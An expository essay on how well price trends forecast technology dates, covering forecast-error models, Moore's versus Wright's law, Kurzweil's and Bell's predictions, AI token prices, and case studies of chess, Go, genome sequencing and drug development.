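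Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, so fast progress improves the precision of forecast dates less than one might hope. Across the 53 technologies, volatility, K, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but suggested it might reflect a trade-off between risk and return in technological investment.

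By that rule, a technology whose price halves every two years has a volatility of about 0.28. At that volatility, a forecast made from 20 years of data for a date 20 years ahead has an error of about seven years. Information per dollar takes about 20 years to grow a thousandfold at this pace, so even a forecaster who knew the right threshold could easily be wrong by seven years, even if the trend continued unbroken.

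The range of possible dates extends further after the trend's date than before it, although dividing by the drift gives the same error in both directions. If the price falls more slowly than expected, shocks have more time to accumulate before it reaches the threshold. In the DRAM example, the trend reaches a hundredfold fall after 10.2 years. The two-in-three range extends about three years before that date and more than five years after it, and the 95% range runs from about 5 to 25 years.

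The same method can estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price had no tendency to rise or fall. The chance that solar would be the cheaper of the two reached 50% around 2024. Making the competitor's price more volatile did not change that date, but it made the outcome less certain both before and after 2024. They also estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

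### Time or cumulative production?

A forecast that extends a price trend through time assumes that cost depends on how much time has passed. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright related cost to production instead. He found that the cost of building an airplane fell by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this Wright's law, or the experience curve, and often explain it by what workers and managers learn on the job. In the same literature, "Moore's law" means any exponential fall in a product's cost over time, even if the product contains no transistors.

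*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas with hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The gap between them widened at longer horizons but was only borderline statistically significant. A formula that used annual instead of cumulative output did worse at short horizons. Another, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

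They also found that information technologies follow the same kinds of curve as other products, only faster. That supports pooling information technologies with chemicals and consumer goods to estimate forecast errors, as Farmer and Lafond later did.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with the random-walk approach on 51 technologies. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the hindcasts used actual production figures for the years being forecast. Someone using Wright's law to predict a date has to forecast production as well.

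The two laws are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, and a 1% increase in it lowers cost by ω%, then cost falls at the steady rate ω × r, which is Moore's law. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For DRAM, Lafond and colleagues estimated r = 0.634 and ω = 0.68, which together imply that the logarithm of the price falls by 0.43 a year, compared with a measured 0.446.

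Irregular growth in production could in principle distinguish the laws, but cumulative production grows at a nearly steady rate because adding up all past output smooths out much of the irregularity. For DRAM, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.253 for production and 0.133 for cumulative production.

Making more units may lower the cost, but a lower cost also leads people to buy more units, and either effect would produce the same curve. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) addresses this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War, when demand depended mainly on the needs of the battlefield. Output also rose steeply before leveling off and falling, so production did not simply follow time.

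For example, monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 vehicles in September 1943 and had dropped dramatically by the following spring, but the labor needed per vehicle kept falling almost continuously. This suggests that accumulated experience was reducing the labor needed, since economies of scale should have shrunk along with output. Across the datasets, one of which covered more than 500 products, experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. The balance varied widely between products, however, and weapons made in the 1940s are weak evidence of the balance for computer chips.

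### What happens if investment slows?

Moore's law and Wright's law give different price forecasts once growth in production slows. Under Moore's law, the price keeps falling at the same rate, whereas under Wright's law it falls more slowly because cumulative production takes longer to double.

For DRAM, Lafond and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold fall in price requires cumulative production to grow about 870-fold. That takes 11 years at the historical rate of growth and 21 years at half that rate, and it would take nearly a thousand years if annual output stopped growing. Moore's law gives about ten years in all three cases. If experience and time both matter, as the wartime data suggest, a slowdown in production would delay the date, but by less than Wright's law implies.

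Solar power will probably test whether Moore's law or Wright's law forecasts better within the next decade or so. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so their growth must slow before then. Moore's law gives a median solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for the energy transition. With costs falling by 12% a year, the difference is a delay of three to five years. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this small compared with the other uncertainties, and they think it is still an open question which law forecasts better.

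A forecaster who extends a price curve for decades may therefore be assuming, without saying so, that the industry will keep growing exponentially. No market can do that forever, so for distant dates this assumption can be more doubtful than the price trend itself.

### What the error bars leave out

The hindcasts cover only technologies that got cheaper. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of the original 66, including gasoline, crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, because these did not improve at a statistically significant rate. They selected technologies using each one's full record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled might have looked promising to that forecaster but been excluded from the hindcasts. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly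 constant. The error formula therefore applies to a technology that keeps improving and does not include the risk that it stops.

The remaining technologies are not a random sample either. Many come from published studies of experience curves, which are more likely to cover products whose costs clearly fell, so Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias.

There is also little evidence about forecasts of distant dates. Estimating the drift requires five yearly changes, so only nine of the 53 series are long enough for even one 20-year forecast. Two of those, transistors and DRAM, are information technologies. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for the mid-2040s had a horizon about twice as long as the longest in the main test.

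The model's error range only partly accounts for breaks in a trend. Some of the 53 technologies went through such breaks, which contributed to the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured. But the model has a constant drift, so a lasting change in drift can push the price far outside the range. The 800-fold gap between DRAM's price in 2026 and its old trend, extended from 2011, is a miss of nearly three standard deviations. Under the model, a miss that large in that direction has a probability of well under 1%.

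A trend can also break because progress speeds up. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and conclude that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over shorter ones. Farmer and Lafond suggest a limit of about 50 years for that approximation.

Forecasters can predict some breaks in a cost trend by splitting the cost into parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, while the other investment costs of a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up a growing share of the total, so the overall decline has to slow. A single trend fitted to the total would not predict this slowdown. They expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35.

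Farmer had earlier been skeptical of such floors. In 2022, he and his co-authors in the energy study noted that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the minimums built into climate models, and said they knew of no empirical evidence for imposing any minimum. The two positions are compatible because the floor for wind comes from measured costs that stayed flat for almost three decades, whereas modelers had assumed the floors for solar. Solar installation costs have also fallen about as fast as panel prices.

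New technologies are the hardest to forecast, because they have little history for estimating drift or volatility. Way and colleagues' hindcasts were less accurate for electrolyzers, which split water to make hydrogen, than for solar, wind and batteries, although the wide error ranges reflected this. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) compared forecasts of electrolyzer costs under different assumptions about learning. In some forecasts, experience with one type of electrolyzer or in one region also lowered costs for the others, and in some it did not. The forecasts differed widely, though all the assumptions were plausible.

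## Does a predictable total make particular inventions predictable?

A forecaster who knew the price of computing in 2040 would still have to work out what people will have built with it. Kurzweil concedes this while explaining why trends are predictable, in a July 2005 lecture published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006). He said it was hard to predict whether Google's share price would be higher in three years or which wireless standard would win. But if someone asked him for the cost of a MIPS of computing in 2010, or of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012, he said, "I can give you a figure and it is likely to be correct."

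He justified this with a comparison from thermodynamics. Physicists can very precisely predict the pressure and temperature of a gas with trillions of trillions of molecules, even though nobody can predict the path of any one of them. Research projects and companies are like the molecules, and computing per dollar is like the pressure or temperature. Kurzweil made the same distinction in a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, where he said that forecasters "cannot predict reliably what will happen to a specific project."

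### How far the gas analogy goes

A gas behaves regularly because its molecules move almost independently, so their deviations cancel out. The typical error in an average of N independent quantities is 1/√N times the error in one of them. For a trillion trillion molecules, that factor is a trillionth. An industry has far fewer parts, but averaging still helps. If 100 projects typically miss their cost targets by 40%, and their misses are unrelated, the average across all 100 typically misses by only about 4%.

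Averaging works much less well when the same events affect many projects at once. If the typical error of one project is σ and the errors of any two projects have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding projects shrinks the second term but not the first. With a correlation of 0.25, the average of a million projects would miss by 20%, half as much as a single project. If the projects were independent, the average would miss by 0.04%.

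Shared shocks are common in information technology. The floods in Thailand stopped several disk factories at once, and in 2026 demand from AI data centers raised prices across the memory industry. Farmer and Lafond estimate that a typical shock moves the price of DRAM by more than 30% in a year, far more than a gas fluctuates.

Some of the regularity may even come from coordination, the opposite of what the analogy assumes. In *The Folly of Prediction* (1999), Gordon Bell, who had run research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, described Moore's law as the collective behavior of researchers, suppliers, chip makers and customers. He traced it to a product cycle that yields a new generation of chips every three years. Companies that keep to a common schedule will produce a smoother trend than companies that ignore each other, but they can also fall behind together.

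According to *Thermodynamics, entropy and disorder in futures studies*, an article that takes up Kurzweil's comparison, futurists usually misuse the second law of thermodynamics. That criticism does not undermine Kurzweil's argument, which relies only on the simpler idea that many small deviations cancel. The argument is weaker because even an exact law for the total would not let anyone predict the parts. A vast number of arrangements of molecules have the same pressure. Computing per dollar can likewise double because chips run faster, have more cores or get cheaper. Someone who knew in 2002 exactly how computations per dollar would grow could still have expected the processors of 2016 to run at far higher clock speeds than they did.

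### Kurzweil's predictions of products

The 2005 lecture also gives dates for particular technologies, which correspond to individual molecules in Kurzweil's gas analogy. He expected phones that translate speech to be routine in the early 2010s, and eyeglasses that write images directly onto the retina at about the same time. He presented robotic blood cells as a scenario for around 2020. None of these dates follows from the analogy, which he had presented a few minutes earlier.

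Kurzweil had also given a reason to doubt them. He said that about 90% of the teams whose business plans he read would build what they promised if they got the money, but that 90% to 95% of their projects would fail anyway, because other things they needed to succeed in the market would not be in place. He called these things "enabling factors". He began studying technology trends to time his own inventions better. A price curve can help by ruling out dates when the necessary computing would cost too much, but it covers only one of the enabling factors.

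In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil defended several of his product predictions for 2009. Critics had marked the translating phone as a failure. He replied that no such phones had been on sale as of June 2009, but that by December translation apps were among the most popular programs for several kinds of phone. For displays that project images onto the eye, he pointed to headsets from Microvision and NEC and to military use. To show that three-dimensional chips were common, he cited the image sensors in cameras. Each dispute is about how good or how widespread a product was. Whichever side was right, computing per dollar could have followed his curve exactly. This is one reason scoring his predictions is, in the words of IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, "a difficult and contentious exercise."

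A broad prediction is safer than a narrow one because many products can fulfill it. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he later counted phones in shirt pockets and music players worn on a sleeve as examples. A prediction this broad is more like a prediction of a total, since it does not matter which company or design succeeds, but it is less useful to anyone deciding what to build.

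### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil extends the same reasoning to whole technologies. A single technology usually improves along an S-curve: slowly at first, then exponentially, then slowly again as it nears a limit. The standard formula is the logistic function:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here P is performance per dollar, L is the limit, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the year in which the technology reaches half its limit. An exponential curve fitted to the early years will eventually be much too high.

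A series of S-curves can still add up to exponential growth. Suppose each new technology has a limit 100 times as high as the previous one and reaches its midpoint ten years later. The combined curve then rises a hundredfold per decade, or doubles every 1.5 years, with some waviness where one technology replaces another. This calculation uses only the size of each step and the time between steps. The result is the same whether the next technology is made of silicon, carbon or DNA, so a forecaster can't use the smooth curve to tell which one it will be.

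Kurzweil counts five successive technologies behind the growth in computing per dollar: the electromechanical punch-card machines of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, the pressure to develop an alternative moved transistors from radios into computers. This mechanism is plausible, but five technologies provide only four transitions, and the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the next one will happen on time. If a successor arrives five years late, the curve flattens until it arrives, and every later date moves back by five years.

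History gives some support for trusting the total over engineers' forecasts. In 1972, Bell predicted that semiconductors would improve for six more years and then level off. He later explained that, as an engineer, he had been unable to see beyond the next two generations of products, which took about three years each. Someone who knew much less about chips would have made a better prediction by extending the curve.

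Predicting which technology will come next is harder. In 1969, when computer memory consisted of tiny magnetic cores, a panel of experts advised the US Naval Supply Command on the next 15 years of computing. Bell recalls that cores seemed likely to remain in production through the 1970s, but semiconductor memory "appeared from nowhere" and replaced them.

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to succeed the flat integrated circuit, and in 1999 he considered carbon nanotubes a likely material. Computing per dollar has kept growing since then, though more slowly than he forecast, and AI chips sold in 2026 are still made of silicon. He was partly right about the move to three dimensions. In 2010 he cited stacked memory chips as an early example, and stacked memory now sits next to AI processors. But a correct forecast of the price of computing would not have helped a company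 that had designed its products around nanotubes.

### What else an invention needs

Cheap computing can't substitute for a method that nobody has found. Bell spent a year working on computerized speech and predicted in 1960 that speech recognition would arrive by 1980. He later called it a 40-year problem and said he was usually "optimistic by a factor of two." He also cites a rule from the chip designer Carver Mead that a new phenomenon takes 11 years to go from first observation to commercial success, though Bell's own examples range from 11 years for the transistor to a couple of years for the web. Even if the delay were always 11 years, a forecaster would need to know when the discovery would happen, which price trends don't show.

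Most products also depend on parts that improve at a different pace. In 1996, Bell bet a friend that videophones would be in wide use by 2001, but he expected to lose by the time he described the bet. Processor speeds had been growing by 20% to 40% a year, while the telephone network was improving by only about 15%. ISDN, the telephone companies' digital service at the time, was too slow for video by a factor of 10 to 20. At 15% a year, closing that gap would take 16 to 21 years, however cheap processors became.

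In 1981, the head of AT&T's long-distance division expected ISDN to be everywhere by 1985, but people had no use for it yet. By the time they had computers to connect, they wanted something faster.

Regulators can add years as well. In his 2005 lecture, Kurzweil described mice that ate as much as they liked and stayed slim after researchers switched off a gene in their fat cells. He expected a drug that did the same for people within five to ten years, even allowing for delays at the US Food and Drug Administration. No such drug was on the market by 2015, although DNA sequencing had become vastly cheaper in the meantime. Cheaper sequencing helps researchers find a promising gene, but they still have to wait to see how a drug affects patients.

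Suppose a forecaster gives each of five conditions an 80% chance of holding by a certain year. Computing per dollar reaches the threshold, someone has found a method, the other parts are ready, enough people want the product, and regulators permit it. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

0.8⁵ = 0.33

If a perfect price forecast made it certain that computing would reach the threshold, the overall chance would rise only to 0.8⁴, or 41%, because the other four conditions would still be uncertain. For an even chance overall, each of the five conditions would need a probability of 87%.

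The same arithmetic tends to make forecast dates too early, because an invention has to wait for its last condition to be met. If each of the five conditions is equally likely to be met at any time in the same ten-year period, each takes five years on average, but the last takes an average of 8.3 years. A forecaster who estimates every condition without bias but uses the date of only one will usually be too early.

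Assuming independence probably makes the estimate too low, because cheap computing attracts both researchers who look for methods and investors who pay for the missing parts. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the chance of meeting all five would be 80%. At worst, if each condition failed only when the other four held, the chance would be zero.

Competition between different methods also helps, but only modestly. If three independent methods are each 80% likely to work, the chance that at least one works is 99%, yet the chance of getting the product rises only from 33% to 41%, because all three need the same parts, customers and permits. Kurzweil's failure rate for projects is compatible with better odds than these for an invention, since nineteen companies can fail while a twentieth succeeds, but it does suggest that predicting which company will succeed is hard.

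### Price per token and price per task

The price trend may also measure the wrong thing. AI companies charge for language models by the token, which is often a word or part of one. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that matched earlier models on six tests, and found declines of ninefold to 900-fold a year. For models at least as good as GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, the decline was 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4 did better on those questions for 12 cents per million. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were also the most recent, so they might not last.

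The cost of having a model review a contract or repair a program is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. Newer reasoning models often use more tokens because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth and a model uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs the customer the same amount.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by calculating the cost of running an entire test. They combined the number of tokens each model used with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the models with the best trade-off between price and performance, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They attribute the difference between their result and Epoch AI's to the growing number of tokens models use, a later starting date that misses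 the early price cuts, and a larger sample of models.

During the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew larger and did more reasoning. So an application quickly gets cheaper to run if it needs only last year's level of performance, but gets more expensive if it always needs the best available model.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. His index covers the whole range of models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level of capability, and adjusts list prices for capability as measured by public benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year. All of that decline came from new, more capable models; the average price that companies charged per token rose slightly. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025,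 when companies released important new models, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

| Series | Fall in price per year | Years to a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: per token, fastest milestone | 900-fold | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI: per token, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI: per token, slowest milestone | 9-fold | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues: per test at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 |
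| Zhu: per token, all models, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 9.0 |

Even Zhu's figure is imprecise. His 95% interval for the rate would put the hundredfold fall between 5 and 42 years away. He could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, which matters most to a customer. This is weak evidence that the price did not fall, because he had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months, and his series include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in another dataset. Emberson and Roodman, who compiled that dataset, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

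Computing per dollar grew by roughly 30% to 50% a year in the GPU data, so it would have been a poor guide to any of the faster declines. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given score by a factor of about three a year, more than hardware or competition did. A forecaster who assumed that a task needed a fixed amount of computing, and waited for chips to become cheap enough, would have predicted that these applications would arrive later than they did. The missing conditions usually delay an invention, but a better method can also bring it forward by reducing the computing it needs.

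### Bell's law

Gordon Bell's predictions are the best evidence that a price trend can predict new products. According to All About Circuits' *Gordon Bell, the Master Architect of Personal Computers, Dies at 89*, he first stated his law publicly in 1970: "Roughly every decade a new, lower-priced computer class forms." Each class has its own price range, programming platform, network and interface, and creates a new industry. Bell repeated the prediction in a talk at MIT in 1972, before the personal computer industry existed.

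*Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (2008) explains how better chips lead to new kinds of computer. Manufacturers can use them to offer more performance at the same price, or the same performance in a smaller, cheaper machine. The number of components in a given area of chip grew about a hundredfold per decade, so a small fraction of a chip could do the work of a whole chip from ten years earlier. Mainframes appeared in the early 1950s, minicomputers in the 1960s, and home computers in the late 1970s. Handheld organizers and mobile phones used the same approach from about 1990.

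This is a considerable success for a forecast made in the early 1970s. It worked partly because a computer class is a broad category. Two to several hundred companies compete to establish a new class, and most can fail without affecting the forecast. A general-purpose computer can also take on new uses through software, so Bell did not have to guess what people would do with it.

The law gives a direction for prices and an interval of roughly a decade, but no year, manufacturer or use. Bell believed that IBM held back the personal computer by about that long when it chose an Intel processor that could address only a small amount of memory. A single design decision could therefore shift a product's arrival by as much as the whole interval.

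Bell also set conditions other than price. He wrote that disks, networks and displays had to improve about as fast as chips before a new class of computers could form. In 2008 he expected dust-sized wireless sensors to become the largest class, numbering in the tens of billions, but said they would first need new applications. Dust-sized computers have not become a mass product.

His forecast for phones was much better. He expected the phone, camera, music player and satellite navigation device to merge into a single machine by about 2010, and that machine to become the personal computer of most of the four billion people who did not use a PC. Those functions were already merging when he wrote, so his forecast was short-range and drew on much more than the price of chips. He also saw potential in a $100 laptop for children in poor countries, which cost $188 to make in late 2007. Falling chip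 prices made both devices cheaper to build, but phones reached billions of people and the laptop reached far fewer. To predict that in 2008, a forecaster would have had to know about mobile networks and what people wanted to carry.

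## Which particular technologies arrived when the price trend said they would?

Computers beat the world chess champion almost exactly when the trend in their playing strength implied. Forecasts of the $1,000 genome based on sequencing costs would have missed by four to nine years. A computer became the strongest Go player close to the date one expert had predicted, but by a method he had not expected. Cheap sequencing has led to some new medicines, though not to cheaper drug development.

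### Chess

The first famous forecast about computer chess failed badly. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. According to a chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), chess programs had a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1956 and passed 2700, the level of a world champion, in 1997. They gained about 46 points a year, but would have needed to gain 190 a year to reach that level in ten years.

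Simon and Newell had no rating scale and almost no past results to extend. The Elo system, which the international chess federation adopted in the early 1970s, rates players by their results against each other. A player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect to score this fraction of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 100-point lead over an opponent is expected to score 64%. Computers could enter human tournaments and earn ratings, so a forecaster could measure the gap between the best program and the human champion in points.

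Programmers also had a method that improved reliably with faster hardware. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on until it runs out of time. It then scores the final positions with a simple rule, such as counting the pieces on each side, and works backward to the best move. Kurzweil (1992), in *A Formula for Intelligence*, estimated that looking one move or countermove further takes about eight times as much computing. Choosing the first move by searching every line to the end of the game would take 40 billion years.

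Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs, had versions of Belle that searched to different depths play each other. He found that each additional step of depth added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. An eightfold increase in speed is three doublings, so by Kurzweil's estimate each doubling added about 67 points.

A much later experiment gives nearly the same figure. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a LessWrong essay, reports that eight times as much computing added 189 points to the rating of a 2013 version of the program Stockfish, or 63 points per doubling. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy noted in a blog post that chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Gains of this kind explain that pattern.

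In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 2000. In a 1992 column, he rated the best programs at about 2600 and the world champion at 2800, and wrote that computers were gaining "a remarkably consistent 45 points each year." At that rate, they would draw level in 4.4 years, or early 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 under standard tournament time controls (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in chess AI*).

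Growth in computing alone gives a similar answer. At 65 points per doubling, a 200-point gap takes 3.1 doublings to close. Programs would have caught up in spring 1997 if computing power doubled every 18 months, or in late 1998 if it doubled every two years. The gap was small, so a moderate error in the rate would not have changed the date much.

In January 1988, a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." The computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that November. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built the machine, recounted Kasparov's wrong forecast in *Scientific American*.

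The trend matched the 1997 date partly by luck. At a gain of 45 points a year, a machine that is level with the champion today would have scored 44% against him on average a year ago and would score 56% a year from now. Either side could easily win a six-game match at any of those strengths. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch by a single point. The trend therefore pointed to a period of several years in which a computer was likely to win a match.

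In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. A straight line between the ends of Moravec's chart reaches Levy's 1971 rating, 2380, in 1990. Deep Thought beat him in December 1989. The line relies on hindsight because it ends at the 1997 result, but it shows how steady the progress was.

Levy (1997) later compared two decades of expert predictions with two kinds of extrapolation, one from the number of positions a chess computer examines per second and the other from the yearly gain in playing strength, which also reflects better programming. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement. Her estimates for chess were noisy but consistent with an even split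 between the two.

In the Stockfish experiment, software contributed at least as much as hardware. Between 2013 and 2021, processors priced under about $1,000 became eight times as fast, but the 2013 program would have needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version. By the essay's estimate, hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress, depending on the figure used for the total gain in rating. If only hardware had improved, at the same pace, the 2013 program would have taken about 13 years to reach the level that computer chess reached in eight.

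Money also brought the date forward. Computer companies lent chess programmers their most powerful machines for prestige, and researchers built chips that only played chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that designers in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration paid heavily to increase their computing power faster than hardware improved.

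Deep Blue's victory is therefore a poor test of any forecast for a $1,000 computer. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while the 2021 processor in the Stockfish experiment managed 78 million, so its speed was still not available at that price in 2021. Yet in 2006 the program Deep Fritz had already beaten the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a machine with ordinary Intel processors. A forecast that waited for Deep Blue's speed at $1,000 would have been at least 15 years late, though the comparison is rough because programs do different amounts of work on each position.

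### Go

Kurzweil did not expect the method that worked for chess to work for the board game Go. He wrote in the 1992 column that the sequences of moves that matter in Go are too long for look-ahead alone, and that a program would need to make deep judgments about a position. Counting pieces, which works well enough in chess, is a poor way to tell who is winning at Go. He thought neural networks might learn to make such judgments from examples.

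This was a good guess about the method, but forecasters couldn't use it to predict a date. They had a trend for the price of computing, but nobody knew how to program the judgment, so nobody could say how much computing it would take.

Experts disagreed about when a computer would beat the best humans at Go. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or even longer. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's principal designer, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that engineers could build a champion-level machine within ten years using the same kind of intensive search as Deep Blue. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

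Hsu got the date right but was wrong to assume that the winning program would search the way Deep Blue did. AlphaGo did search ahead, but it relied on neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to suggest promising moves and judge positions. In its first match against a professional, in 2015, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It did far more computing on each one, using 176 GPUs and more than a thousand ordinary processors. AlphaGo needed cheap computing, but nobody could have worked out how much from what a Deep Blue for Go would need.

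The past results of Go programs were a better guide to when they would match professionals than the price of computing or most experts. Grace found that the programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Handicap stones are placed on the board before play to help the weaker player. In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a start of four stones. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up with him in 2018, but AlphaGo reached that level in 2016. Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, guessed in 2014 that catching up would take perhaps ten years.

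Extrapolating a trend in measured results accounts for new methods, even ones the forecaster cannot foresee. It assumes that researchers will keep finding them at the same rate, which is a large assumption, but a forecaster who extrapolates only the price of computing also has to assume something about methods.

### The $1,000 genome

The $1,000 genome should have been the easiest of these technologies to predict. Laboratories could already sequence human genomes, and the threshold was itself a price, so the forecast depended only on the trend continuing and needed no assumption linking price to arrival.

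In 2004 the US National Human Genome Research Institute began funding research to sequence a genome for $100,000 within five years and for $1,000 within ten. These were engineering targets, and they required the cost to fall much faster than the trend. Sequencing a genome cost $18.5 million that October, so the cost had to halve every eight or nine months to reach $1,000 by 2014. Since 2001 it had halved about every 16 months.

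In NHGRI's figures, the cost kept falling at a moderate pace until late 2007, when the centers began to replace Sanger sequencing, the method behind the first human genome, with instruments that read enormous numbers of DNA fragments at once. Between January and October 2008, the cost of a genome fell from about $3.1 million to $340,000. (The summary in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives about $750,000 for October, which is the July figure.) In the four years from October 2007, the cost fell more than 900-fold, halving every five months.

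The cost met the first target on time, falling below $100,000 in the second half of 2009. It then fell more slowly, halving only every 2.7 years from October 2011 to May 2022. It dropped below $1,000 around 2019, five years after the institute's second target.

Simply extending the trend would not have given a reliable date either, as three hindcasts from the same data show:

| Date of forecast | Cost of a genome | Past data used | Halving time | Forecast for $1,000 |
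|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | $18.5 million | From September 2001 | 16 months | 2023 |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | From September 2001 | 20 months | 2028 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | From October 2007 | 5 months | End of 2012 |

The last forecast was almost seven years too early, even though the cost needed to fall by only a factor of eight. It assumed that the one-time gain from a new generation of machines would continue. The 2007 forecast was nine years too late because it used only data from the old method. Errors this large are not unusual for such a volatile technology. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a typical ten-year forecast for sequencing is off by more than five years.

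People also disagree about when the $1,000 genome arrived. The manufacturer Illumina announced it on schedule, in January 2014, for a system of ten machines that cost at least $10 million. Illumina counted chemicals, sample preparation and wear on the machines, and assumed that a laboratory kept all ten busy. NHGRI's figure for 2014 was between $4,000 and $6,000. NHGRI also counts overhead, such as administration and utilities, and spreads the price of equipment over three years. Few centers had the new machines at the time. Both definitions are reasonable, but they give arrival dates about five years apart.

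The same problem affects current prices. The institute last updated its series in 2022, when a genome cost $525. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) promotes a genome for less than $100, but the company sells sequencing machines, and its price is not comparable with the institute's figure, which includes a center's staff and overhead. If the institute's series had continued to halve every 2.7 years, a genome would cost about $170 in late 2026 and would reach $100 around 2029.

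### Medicines from cheap genomes

People expected cheap sequencing to lead to new medicines. In June 2000 Francis Collins, who led the public Human Genome Project, said that genetic diagnosis of diseases would arrive within ten years and that treatments would begin to appear perhaps five years after that. He did not say how cheap sequencing would have to be. The assumption was that knowing which genes are involved in a disease would let researchers develop drugs for it.

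Some treatments did arrive on this schedule. In 2003 researchers found that mutations in the PCSK9 gene can cause dangerously high cholesterol, and in 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first two drugs that block the protein it encodes. The approvals came twelve years after the discovery, even though the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than ten-thousandfold in that time.

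Drug development as a whole became more expensive while sequencing became cheaper. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. The paper called this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backward.

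The blog post *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* reports that by 2010 a new drug took an average of $2.17 billion in research spending, including the cost of failures. An 80-fold decline in new drugs per research dollar since 1950 implies that the equivalent cost that year was about $27 million. As a joke, the post extends the curve to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's economic output.

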